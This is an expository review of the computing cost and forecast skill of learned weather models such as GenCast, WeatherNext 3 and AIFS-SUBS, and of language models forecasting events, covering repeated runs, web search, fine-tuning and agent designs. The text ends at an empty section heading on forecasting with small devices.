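A physical model that moves forward in ten-minute steps needs 2,160 steps for a 15-day forecast. A learned model takes the state of the atmosphere at two recent times and predicts the change over the next 6, 12 or 24 hours. It adds this change to the current state, feeds the result back in and repeats. With 12-hour steps, a 15-day forecast takes 30 steps.

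The training data come mainly from ERA5, a reanalysis produced by ECMWF. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather over the whole globe by combining old observations with a physical model.

Most early learned models were trained to minimize squared error, which makes them forecast an average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a weak storm in both places. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes an ensemble made by perturbing the starting state of one such model, GraphCast. The ensemble was overconfident, and it had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, on only 27% of the targets tested.

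GenCast uses diffusion. At each 12-hour step, it starts from random noise and repeatedly refines it into a plausible change in the weather, given the two previous states. Different noise produces a different ensemble member. The refinement takes a lot of computing. If each step needed 20 refinements, each ensemble member would take 600 passes through the network for a 15-day forecast.

Newer models need only one pass through the network per forecast step. The network receives random numbers along with the current weather state, and developers train it to turn them into a realistic range of forecasts. In the simplest version, the network makes two forecasts from the same starting state with different random numbers, and training minimizes the pair's fair continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

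With two forecasts, this score is zero if the outcome falls between them, and otherwise equals the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. The network generates the two forecasts from independent random numbers, so it can't reliably make one high and the other low. Its average score is best when its forecasts vary as much as the weather does. If they vary more, both will often land far from the outcome on the same side, and if they vary less, the outcome will often fall outside them.

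### From GenCast to WeatherNext 3

Google DeepMind's GenCast was the first learned model to beat ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on most targets at a similar resolution. ECMWF now runs a learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside ENS, and Google runs WeatherNext 3 (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Grid spacing | Members | Method | CRPS result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast (2023) | 0.25° (about 28 km) | 50 | Diffusion | Significantly better than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets |
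| AIFS ENS, version 2 (May 2026) | About 30 km | 50, plus one from an undisturbed start | Injected noise | Better than ENS for rain at gauges |
| WeatherNext 3 (September 2026) | 0.1° (about 11 km) at the surface, mostly 0.25° higher up | 64 | Injected noise | About 10% better than AIFS ENS above the surface in the first week |

The GenCast result comes from forecasts for 2019, when ENS had twice its present grid spacing. The comparison of WeatherNext 3 with AIFS ENS covers only six weeks in July and August 2026. Rasp and colleagues warn that the scores depended on how the data were converted between grids, especially near the surface.

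One 15-day GenCast member takes about 8 minutes on one of Google's TPUv5 chips, so 50 members take 6.7 chip-hours. A WeatherNext 3 member takes 6.3 minutes on four TPUv5p chips, so all 64 members take about 27 chip-hours. WeatherNext 3 uses about three times as much chip time per member as GenCast, but its surface grid has more than six times as many points and its surface forecasts are hourly.

Google uses some of the computing it saves to update the forecast more often. Most global models start a new forecast every six hours, but WeatherNext 3 starts one every hour, using the latest satellite images. If every update has 64 members and runs for 15 days, this requires about 27 chips running continuously. Hourly updates take six times as much computing as six-hourly ones and give users 2 to 3 hours more lead time on rain forecasts, mainly for the first hours ahead.

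### How large the improvement is

WeatherNext 3 improved the CRPS of forecasts above the surface by roughly 5% over WeatherNext 2, which was released a little over a year earlier. This is equivalent to forecasting about six hours further ahead with the same accuracy.

At weather stations, WeatherNext 3's CRPS for temperature at short lead times was up to 40% lower than that of ENS, even at stations that Rasp and colleagues had kept out of training. But part of WeatherNext 3 learns directly from station measurements, while the ENS forecasts had only a simple adjustment for altitude. In tests by Baran and colleagues, statistical correction lowered the CRPS of ECMWF's raw temperature forecasts by about 31% on day 1. If correction lowered the CRPS of ENS by the same amount here, WeatherNext 3's advantage would shrink from 40% to about 13%. This estimate is rough because correction is harder at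 stations with no past data, and today's finer ENS grid probably leaves less to correct.

For rain, the size of the gain depends on which observations the forecasts are scored against. At short lead times, WeatherNext 3 had a CRPS up to 60% lower than ENS and WeatherNext 2 against a satellite-based estimate, 30% lower against US radar and 10% lower against rain gauges. The satellite estimate was also one of its training targets, so radar and gauges are fairer tests.

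### What the efficiency ratios compare

| Claim | Learned forecast | Physical forecast |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 times less energy | AIFS ENS, about 30 km | ENS, 9 km |
| About 200 times less energy | One 46-day member of AIFS-SUBS, about 1°, 18 levels | One 46-day member of the IFS, about 0.3°, 137 levels |
| About 920 times faster | The same AIFS-SUBS forecast | The same IFS forecast |
| 0.3% of the computing | One forecast from NOAA's learned global model | One forecast from NOAA's older physical model |

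The first claim comes from ECMWF and the last from NOAA, the US weather agency. The other two come from *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026), which describes ECMWF's learned model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The IFS is ECMWF's physics-based model.

Each ratio covers only running the forecast. NOAA's 0.3% (a factor of about 330) is also for a single forecast, so it doesn't show how much the agency's learned ensemble saves.

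The two AIFS-SUBS ratios differ because the IFS runs on CPUs and AIFS-SUBS runs on GPUs. The figures imply that the GPU hardware drew about 4.6 times as much power as the CPU hardware while it ran. The electricity bill would therefore fall by a factor of 200 rather than 920.

Part of each saving comes from the coarser grid. The IFS has about 3.3 times as many grid points in each direction as AIFS-SUBS. By the cube rule for weather models, running the IFS on the coarser grid would cut its computing by a factor of about 35. This leaves a factor of about six for everything else, including AIFS-SUBS's fewer levels. For AIFS ENS, the grid accounts for a factor of about 40 by the same calculation, which leaves about 25 for everything else.

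The larger ratios still matter to users who care only about skill, because AIFS-SUBS on its coarse grid roughly matches the full-resolution IFS, while a coarser IFS would probably be less accurate. But a 1° forecast can't provide detail for a mountain valley, so for users who need that detail, the ratios compare two different products.

### Training, reanalysis and the starting state

Training can be a small or large part of a model's total computing time. The main training stage for AIFS-SUBS took about four days on 16 A100 GPUs, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours. WeatherNext 3 needed 13.7 chip-years, or about 120,000 chip-hours, to train its two networks. A year of hourly forecasts would take about 236,000 chip-hours, so including training would raise the first year's total by about half. This probably understates training's contribution because it treats all chips as equal, and nearly two thirds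 of the training time was on a newer, faster chip than the one used for forecasting.

Google can spread most of this computing over several years. To add recent data, it repeats only the last two of ten training stages.

The cost of the reanalysis is harder to assign to one forecast. GenCast was trained on 40 years of ERA5, and WeatherNext 3 used data going back to 1959. Researchers use ERA5 for many other purposes, so one more learned model adds almost nothing to its cost. But ERA5 would not exist without decades of work on physical models and observations.

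Learned models still depend on physical models after training. ECMWF upgraded its physical model in May 2026, which changed the data that learned models receive as their starting state. Google therefore included test data from the new version in WeatherNext 3's final training. A network trained only on data from the old version may become less accurate after an upgrade, so these upgrades create recurring work for developers.

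Most learned models also need a new estimate of the current atmosphere, called an analysis, for every forecast. ECMWF produces it by finding the atmospheric state that best fits both recent observations and a short physics-based forecast. AIFS ENS also takes its members' perturbed starting states from ENS. WeatherNext 3 adds satellite images but still starts from ECMWF's analysis.

For a weather service that produces its own analysis, the computing needed for the analysis limits how much a learned model can save in total. In a hypothetical service where the analysis takes 20% of forecast computing and the physical ensemble takes 80%, a learned ensemble that needs a thousandth of the physical ensemble's computing would cut the total about fivefold, from 100 units to 20.08. A faster learned model would barely reduce the total further. An energy company that downloads a free analysis can ignore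 the computing used to produce it when choosing a model, just as a retailer can ignore the pre-training of a model it downloads.

### Forecasting directly from observations

ECMWF is testing a forecasting method that needs neither an analysis nor a reanalysis. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) describes a prototype called AI-DOP, which trains only on observations, such as satellite soundings and measurements from weather stations, ships and aircraft. It uses the latest 30 hours of observations, in five six-hour windows, to build an internal representation of the atmosphere, then forecasts what the instruments will measure next.

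ECMWF runs two versions of AI-DOP every day, on grids of about 100 and 30 km. Both can produce forecasts within minutes of receiving the latest observations. By contrast, Rasp and colleagues calculate that the newest available global analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old. ECMWF's software prepares new observations for AI-DOP every ten minutes, so AI-DOP could produce forecasts every hour or even every half hour.

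If forecasts like these became as accurate as those that start from an analysis, a weather service could save computing on almost the whole process, and the fivefold limit in the illustration above would disappear. But AI-DOP still uses only some of the available observations, and it must handle the gaps, delays and faulty instruments that the analysis now deals with. It also relies on ECMWF's existing system for collecting and processing observations, which any forecasting method would need.

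### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Average scores mostly reflect ordinary weather, so a model can do well on them but fail on rare events. A 2026 study in *Science Advances* tested forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind separately. ECMWF's physical model forecast these events more accurately than three learned models.

One likely reason is that a record lies outside the range of the network's training data for that place and season, so the network has to extrapolate, while the equations in a physical model still apply when temperatures are higher than before. Another is that the learned models in the study were deterministic, and models that minimize squared error tend to forecast values closer to the average than the real extremes. Training with CRPS should reduce this bias toward the average, but it doesn't remove the need to extrapolate. The result may not apply to the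 ensembles that ECMWF, NOAA and Google now run, which are newer than the three models in the study.

Tests of learned ensembles on other extremes are more encouraging. Price and colleagues studied heat above the 99.99th percentile, which a place reaches about once in seven years. They considered a user who must decide whether to prepare, and measured how much the forecasts would save that user compared with relying on climatology, as a share of what perfect forecasts would save. By this measure, GenCast's forecasts one day ahead were 1.9 times as valuable as those of ENS when preparing costs a twentieth of the possible loss.

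However, a place would have reached this level about six times in GenCast's 40 years of training data, so the test provides little evidence about its accuracy in unprecedented heat. The main rain tests of WeatherNext 3 don't cover unprecedented weather either, because they only go up to 4 mm in six hours. Rasp and colleagues left heavier rain for later work because such events were too rare for reliable scores. For tropical cyclones, WeatherNext 3 was slightly more accurate than WeatherNext 2, but its forecasts of wind strength and storm size generally varied too little.

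A fair comparison of how well current ensembles forecast record-breaking weather would apply a proper score to the forecast probability of a record on every day, including days without one. Scoring only the days when records were broken rewards ensembles that exaggerate that probability.

### Weather that is realistic at one place but not across a region

Training on CRPS at each location separately can also produce ensemble members whose values at different locations don't fit together. The usual scores miss this problem because a network scores well if its range of forecasts is right at each location.

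Some WeatherNext 3 ensemble members have hexagonal patterns in their rain forecasts that follow the network's internal grid. In the forecasts trained on station data, a single member can be too warm over the whole globe for six hours, and its temperature can then jump when the network draws new random numbers. The median and other quantiles at each location are mostly free of these faults.

If an ensemble member is too warm everywhere at once, its errors don't cancel out when a grid operator adds up heating demand across a country, so the range of total demand may be too wide. The operator should test the members on regional totals before using them as scenarios. When Rasp and colleagues scored the average and maximum rainfall over larger areas, they found no systematic loss of skill relative to ENS.

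### Longer training or larger networks

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, measured how accuracy improves with more training. They trained five deterministic designs on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020 and tested six-hour forecasts for 2021. The squared error *L* followed a power law:

$$L(D) = \alpha D^{-\beta}$$

Here *D* is the total amount of data the network has processed, counting repeats. For a fixed network, increasing *D* tenfold therefore takes about ten times as much training computation, but it doesn't require ten times as many years of weather data.

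| Model | β | Fall in squared error from doubling *D* | Fall in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.51 | 30% | 16% |
| AIFS | 0.46 | 27% | 15% |
| Pangu | 0.43 | 26% | 14% |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 22% | 12% |
| SFNO | 0.34 | 21% | 11% |

The last two columns follow from the formula, with the typical error as the square root of the squared error.

Yu and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computing, training a smaller network for longer generally worked better than training a larger one briefly. Networks with wider layers also did better than those with more layers and the same number of parameters. Two of the designs worked well with just one main processing layer.

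The power law is based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs), but some designs use hardware much more efficiently than others. During training, Aurora reached 37% of an H100 GPU's peak speed and GraphCast reached 1%, so GraphCast would take about 36 times as long as Aurora to train with the same number of FLOPs. However, GraphCast was more accurate than the other designs for its number of parameters.

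These results are a weak guide to ensemble forecasts ten days ahead. Errors in the starting state grow with time, and halving the six-hour error doesn't halve the CRPS on day 10. For example, WeatherNext 3's core network is wider and deeper than WeatherNext 2's, which implies about 2.4 times as many parameters, and Google also added data and training stages. Together, these changes improved medium-range CRPS by only about 5% for variables above the surface.

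Research on learned models also takes a lot of computing. The scaling experiments used more than 430,000 GPU-hours, about 280 times as many as the main training stage of AIFS-SUBS.

### Forecasts two to six weeks ahead

After about two weeks, the atmosphere has lost most of the information from its starting state. Forecasters then rely on slower patterns, such as the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that moves eastward over several weeks. Forecasts at this range are usually weekly averages and have very little skill, so extra computing has less room to improve them.

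ECMWF has started running AIFS-SUBS in an experimental real-time mode (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*). The model moves forward one day at a time, so a forecast to week 6 takes about 40 steps instead of about 240. This reduces computation and gives errors fewer chances to build up.

Schloer and colleagues compared AIFS-SUBS with the IFS on five years of weather held out of training. After removing each model's average errors, they found that the two had similar fair CRPS for most variables in weeks 3 to 6. AIFS-SUBS was notably worse for tropical temperature in weeks 5 and 6, but it gave useful forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation's storm activity for eight days longer than the IFS.

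Correcting an existing ensemble takes less computing. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues developed a method that corrects the forecast probabilities directly (*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, *Nature*, October 2026).

The method first divides past weather for each place and time of year into five equally likely ranges, from coldest to warmest or driest to wettest. It converts the ensemble into a probability of falling below each boundary, then corrects these probabilities in two ways:

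- It subtracts the average past error. If the forecast probability of the coldest range has averaged 30% at this time of year, but that range occurred only 20% of the time, it subtracts 10 percentage points.
- It fits a linear regression that combines the forecast with the long-run frequency and two recent observations.

The final forecast is the average of the two corrected versions. Each regression has only five coefficients. A global 1.5° grid has about 29,000 cells and there are four boundaries, so forecasting every cell takes only about 116,000 small regressions. Guan and colleagues could therefore retrain the method every day.

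The ranked probability skill score used here adds up the squared errors at the category boundaries and compares the total with climatology's. For AIFS-SUBS in 2025, correction doubled the average skill from 0.03 to about 0.06, which means the error fell from 97% of climatology's to 94%. Winn (2026), in the MIT News article *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, writes that the method doubled the accuracy of a "gold-standard" model. For ECMWF's physical ensemble, which already had the usual correction, the gain in skill was smaller, at 26% to 37% for temperature and 16% to 32% for pressure. Rain forecasts went from almost no skill to a small positive amount.

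Guan and colleagues also entered the method in ECMWF's real-time forecasting competition from September to November 2025, where it placed first for temperature, rain and pressure at both three and four weeks ahead. It beat 34 other teams and the physical models of six weather agencies. The season covered only 13 weeks, but the entry also placed first overall at both lead times in the next season.

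The winning entry still needed a physical ensemble. For rain it used corrected ECMWF forecasts, for pressure it used forecasts that a neural network had already adjusted, and for temperature it averaged the two. The neural network also took ECMWF's ensemble as its input. A weather service that already receives these forecasts can add the correction with very little extra computing, but one that has to produce its own ensemble must count the computing for that ensemble as well as for the regressions.

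Correcting AIFS-SUBS avoids running a physical ensemble but requires past forecasts to learn from. For each date, Guan and colleagues ran a 100-member forecast, plus 10 members for each of the previous 20 years, or 200 more. These extra runs triple the number of simulations the first time a service prepares a given date. The following year, the service can reuse most of the past forecasts unless it has changed the model.

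## Language models forecasting events: model size, repeated runs and search

The weather corrections above rely on years of past forecasts of the same quantity. Nobody has such a record for whether a particular bill will pass by March, so people have usually forecast events like this by reading the news and using their judgment. Large language models can now make these forecasts too. The user gives the model a question, the rules for settling it and the current date, and the model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability, such as 15%. Researchers usually score these forecasts by their squared error, called the Brier score. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

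Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, for what the model reads and writes. A user can spend more on a question in several ways:

- choose a larger model, which usually costs more per token
- let the model reason for longer before it answers
- let it search the web, which gives it more to read
- run it several times on the same question and average the answers
- build an agent that plans its research, searches repeatedly, runs calculations and revises its forecast.

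Many test questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, so these questions come with a forecast that takes no extra computing.

### What repeated runs can gain

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs on the same question can end in different probabilities. Let *m* be the average probability over an unlimited number of runs, *o* the outcome and *V* the variance between runs. The average of *n* runs misses the outcome by (*m* − *o*) plus a chance deviation from *m*. This deviation has a variance of *V*/*n* and is unrelated to the outcome, so the expected score is

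$$E[\text{Brier}_n] = \underbrace{E\big[(m-o)^2\big]}_{\text{floor}} + \frac{V}{n}$$

The formula assumes that the runs are exchangeable, which is reasonable for repeated runs of one model with the same prompt. Suppose the runs average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the event doesn't happen. The expected score is 0.10 for one run and 0.0925 for the average of four, and averaging more runs can't bring it below 0.09.

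In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search ten times on each of 1,587 questions. A single run scored 0.1517, and the average of all ten forecasts scored 0.1417, 6.6% lower. Putting both scores into the formula gives a floor of 0.1406 and a variance of 0.0111, which corresponds to a typical deviation of about 10.5 percentage points.

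| Runs | Brier score | Share of the ten-run gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1517 (measured) | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1461 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.1443 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.1428 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.1417 (measured) | 100% |
| Unlimited | 0.1406 | 111% |

Three runs should therefore achieve about three quarters of the gain from ten runs, with 30% of the computation. The three-quarters figure depends only on the number of runs, so it would be the same for a noisier model. The floor is an estimate, because the single run was one of the ten and may have scored better or worse than a typical run. Even if the true variance were twice as large, the floor would fall only to about 0.1395.

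*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) combined five runs by taking their median instead of their mean. On 965 questions about news events, combining the runs lowered the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, from 0.1861 to 0.1788, or by 3.9%. The formula implies a 5.8% reduction for five runs of GPT-5.1. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-5.1 searched again in every run, while GPT-OSS-120B always received the same news summaries, so combining its runs couldn't make up for information the summaries left out.

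A test in the blog post *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting* fits this explanation. Averaging five GPT-5-mini forecasts based on the same research made little difference. However, the test covered only 30 questions and measured agreement with human forecasters, not with outcomes.

### Getting below the floor

The floor is the error that all runs of a model share. Combining different models can lower it if they make different mistakes. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI bots, tested this on 297 questions in early 2026. The top two bots combined did better than the top bot alone. Groups of up to about ten did similarly well, but larger ones did worse as weaker bots were added.

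Another approach is to have a model read the reasoning behind several forecasts. For each question, Yuan and colleagues generated related ones, such as its opposite, and ran GPT-5.1 on all of them. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the probabilities after reading each group's forecasts and reasoning. The average group had about seven questions, so this took fewer GPT-5.1 runs than averaging ten runs. The revised forecasts scored 0.1375, below the estimated floor for averaging, but the difference from the ten-run average was not statistically significant.

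When the smaller model read only the probabilities, without the reasoning, the improvement over a single run fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. When it instead read ten runs on the same question, the improvement was 8.9%, so the related questions added little accuracy. But they made the forecasts far more consistent. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite were much more likely to add up to 100%.

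An extra step can also make forecasts worse. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts in each group consistent, without training it for the task, the Brier score rose by 4%.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without news, search or market prices. The table shows the models' scores on about 1,500 questions that settled after June 2025, and the paper's listed prices for their output text.

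| Forecast | Price per million tokens | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $75 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $15 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $15 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $75 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Own hardware | 0.210 |
| Same probability for every question | Free | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Own hardware | 0.234 |

The constant forecast is the share of these questions that turned out "yes". Opus costs five times as much per token as Sonnet but was not significantly more accurate in either generation. The newer Opus was slightly worse than the older one. Qwen2.5 was much more accurate with 32 billion parameters than with 7 billion, but the larger model only matched the constant forecast.

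Three of the four Claude models have training data that extends past June 2025 and may include some of the outcomes. Such contamination could exaggerate their lead over Qwen, but it can't easily explain why newer models failed to improve. Sonnet 4.6, which has the most recent training data of the four, didn't come first.

Larger models scored better than smaller ones in *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a study by FutureSearch, which develops web-research agents. FutureSearch generated 1,499 questions about news, business and technology from late 2025. GPT-5 had an error score of 0.149, 4% lower than GPT-5 Mini's 0.155. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.165, 8% lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.179.

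Using a newer generation of model improved forecasts more than using a larger model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, 19% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 Mini beat Gemini 2.5 Pro despite being the small version of GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro agents also determined the outcomes of most questions, with an error rate of about 4%. This may have slightly favored Gemini 3 Pro's own forecasts.

Search probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Better reasoning can help a model work out what happened last week if it has recent articles, but not if it has only the question. The studies also used different questions. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, a far larger gap than any between the Claude models. If many outcomes are close to random, even an excellent model can gain little. Finally, Li and colleagues compared Claude models released within months of one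 another, while FutureSearch's largest improvement came from a new generation of models.

The evidence for longer reasoning is more consistent. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning settings, with the same prompt, and every model scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning and 4.6 without it, on a scale where the average competitor scores zero. All eight comparisons used the same questions, so they are not fully independent.

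### Training a cheaper model to forecast

Users can also train a model on past questions, which moves some of the computing from inference to training. Turtel and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B make eight forecasts for each training question. They scored each forecast against the outcome and adjusted the model to make it more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that scored above the average of the eight.

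| GPT-OSS-120B | Runs | Tokens written per question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 663 | 0.1861 |
| Untrained, median | 5 | 3,313 | 0.1788 |
| Trained on the logarithmic score | 1 | 454 | 0.1653 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 1 | 1,089 | 0.1648 |
| Trained on the Brier score, median | 5 | 5,447 | 0.1610 |

One run of the model trained on the logarithmic score was much more accurate than five runs of the untrained model and generated about a seventh as much text. More text didn't guarantee better forecasts. A version trained on a score that emphasizes probabilities near 50% generated 2,692 tokens per question and scored only 0.1731.

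During training, the model would have written about 51,200 forecasts, given 200 steps, batches of 32 questions and eight attempts at each question. Using one run instead of five saves four runs per question, so the savings would offset those training runs after about 12,800 questions, not counting the computing used to update the model.

About 60% of the estimated gain from training on the logarithmic score came from removing a systematic bias. A simple recalibration fitted to past questions might therefore achieve part of that gain with almost no computing. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced both the training and test questions, so the figures are a vendor's claims about its own approach.

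Much smaller models have also done well, but on an easier test. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, to match Polymarket prices using short news summaries. Training took two to three hours on one H100 GPU, which would cost about $7 to $11 at the retail study's rate of $3.50 an hour. After training, all three came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

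The test measured how closely the models matched prices, not how well they predicted outcomes, and its questions came from the same period as the training questions. The trained models' advantage over Claude also depended on the summaries being short. Longer summaries helped the trained models somewhat but helped Claude significantly more. With short summaries, the three trained sizes performed about equally well, which supports the idea that a larger model helps mainly when it has more information.

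A large improvement can still leave a model far from useful. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate the research and forecasts of a larger one. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). On yes-or-no questions, the model improved from 0.704 to 0.539 with training, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.500.

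### What search costs

Ye and colleagues also tested 12 larger models on 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026, with several forecast dates for each event. The models could search an archive of news published up to the forecast date, read articles and run calculations. In a third setting, they could also keep a notebook from one date to the next. Search improved the average score of all 12 models. The table shows the cost per forecast and the Brier score, on the same 0-to-2 scale, for the five models with published prices.

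| Model | No tools | Search | Search and notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.18, 0.650 | $4.45, 0.554 | $3.38, 0.546 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.25, 0.698 | $5.85, 0.564 | $3.90, 0.571 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.20, 0.708 | $4.49, 0.586 | $3.52, 0.583 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.25, 0.725 | $2.74, 0.589 | $2.02, 0.605 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.28, 0.762 | $2.91, 0.603 | $2.66, 0.598 |

Giving every possible answer the same probability would score 0.771. For GPT-5.6 Sol, search lowered the error by 15% and raised the cost 25-fold. Even without tools, it did slightly better than two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5, did with search. Recent knowledge may partly explain this, because GPT-5.6 Sol's training data end only two weeks before the test period begins.

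The notebook cut costs by 8% to 33% for all five models, because they didn't have to repeat earlier research. It improved forecasts for six of the 12 models and worsened them for the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement came mainly from fewer failed runs, not from better probabilities.

A user who updates forecasts regularly can also save money by searching only when there is news. Another round of research lowered the average Brier score by 0.071 when a lot of new evidence had appeared since the previous date, but by only 0.007 when little had appeared.

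The market price, which is available for free when a question has an active market, scored 0.498, better than every model in every setting. Traders may have had information that was missing from the archive, so this doesn't prove that they reasoned better than the models.

### When search makes forecasts worse

In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) looked for cases where search makes forecasts worse. They tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, and measured skill relative to the market price. Search raised every model's overall skill but lowered skill in six of the 50 combinations of model and time point.

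The effect of search depended strongly on the subject. Search helped all ten models with economic data and sports, but made seven of them worse on politics. GPT-5.2's error on political questions was almost the same as the market's without search, but 48% higher with it. Lee and colleagues used only 30 markets per subject and report no confidence intervals, so some of these differences may be chance.

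More searching didn't always go with better forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 was most skillful when it made four to seven searches and did worse than the market when it made 13 or more. This doesn't show that the extra searches made the forecasts worse, because the model may have searched more when a question was hard.

The models were most useful where the market was uncertain. Seven of the ten were more accurate than the market when prices were between 40 and 60 cents, but all ten were much less accurate when prices were below 10 or above 90 cents. Claude's error was 17% lower than the market's just after a market opened and 83% higher just before it closed. A user could therefore rely on the price when traders largely agree and pay for research mainly on new or evenly balanced questions.

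The choice of search service seems to matter less than whether to search. Metaculus ran 11 bots that used DeepSeek-R1 with different search set-ups, and no provider was clearly best, which is a reason to start with a cheap one.

### Do elaborate agents beat a simple prompt?

Metaculus's own bots provide a simple baseline. They collect news, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the answers. The best of them placed second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, then 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. More elaborate bots have overtaken it, though it stayed in about the top 10%.

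The winner in spring 2026 ran several kinds of research in parallel, including screenshots of the web pages that would settle a question, and combined several runs. It is hard to tell how much these additions help, because nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4, while Metaculus's best simple bot used the older GPT-5.1. Seven of the top ten bots came from hobbyists, so doing well did not require a company's resources.

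The best bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters. On 99 questions, a team of ten professionals gave the actual outcomes probabilities about 1% higher, on average, than a team of the ten best bots did. This difference was not statistically significant, and a year earlier it had been about 22%.

FutureSearch lowered Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score by 6%, from 0.141 to 0.132, by having it research and forecast three to five subquestions before answering the main one. This requires roughly four to six times as many forecasts. The averaging formula implies a similar gain from five plain runs of GPT-5.1, so it makes sense to compare a more elaborate agent with repeated runs at the same total cost.

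In the blog test mentioned earlier, a single call to GPT-5-mini with web search agreed better with human forecasters than a more complex system that used three separate researchers and averaged five forecasts. Switching the single call to GPT-5.1 helped more than any of the additions.

### More capable models can overestimate the upper tail

All the results so far concern questions with a fixed list of answers, or scores that combine several question types. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) instead asked models to forecast numbers by giving five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and scored these forecasts with the CRPS. They tested up to 30 models at a time, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by an index that combines many AI benchmarks.

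In the table, a correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemics that later decline | −0.62 |
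| Simulated steady growth with similar drops | +0.61 |
| US home prices from 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 (not significant) |

The more capable models did worse when a series was accelerating and might reverse. They detected the growth and raised their 90% quantiles to follow it, while their 10% quantiles stayed about the same. Suppose an epidemic could reach 10,000 cases but ends at 200. A 90% quantile of 1,000 has a pinball loss of 80, and one of 10,000 has a loss of 980. The higher quantile is better only if the chance of reaching 10,000 is above 10%.

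Yes-or-no questions can hide this problem. In the strategy game, more capable models did better on them (correlation +0.45). When Merrill and colleagues converted the same quantile forecasts into probabilities of passing a single threshold, more capable models again scored better. The Brier score for one threshold can't exceed 1, however far a model overshoots, whereas the CRPS keeps rising with the size of the miss.

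To separate the effects of size and training, Merrill and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after training to follow instructions. Both the larger size and the extra training made long-range forecasts of simulated epidemics worse. Switching on reasoning didn't solve the problem either, since the correlation in the strategy game was −0.56 among models that used it.

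Telling the models what the numbers represented took almost no computing but helped only sometimes. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date for COVID-19 series, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. Similar information made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could identify the crises when asked. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stop inflation, but its median was about seven million times too high.

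Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their trends had reversed, so these cases don't show how often the problem occurs. The measles data are better evidence because they cover every usable season from 1928 to 1962. A hospital forecasting bed demand during an outbreak should compare models by their CRPS on past outbreaks, including those that faded early, before it pays more for the model with the best benchmark results.

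## Forecasting on small devices and with little computing

Language models that forecast events run in data centres, so users need an internet connection and must send their questions to a provider. Many other forecasts have to come from a machine near the source of the data. A village power system may have an unreliable connection. A hospital may not want its measurements to leave the building, and a factory controller may need an answer sooner than a remote server can reply. Sending every reading from a million meters also costs money, and some governments don't want to depend on a foreign provider for flood or storm warnings.

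On a small device, the model has to fit in memory and finish each forecast before the next data arrive. If the device runs on a battery, energy is limited too.

### Recomputing, caching and fixed-size states

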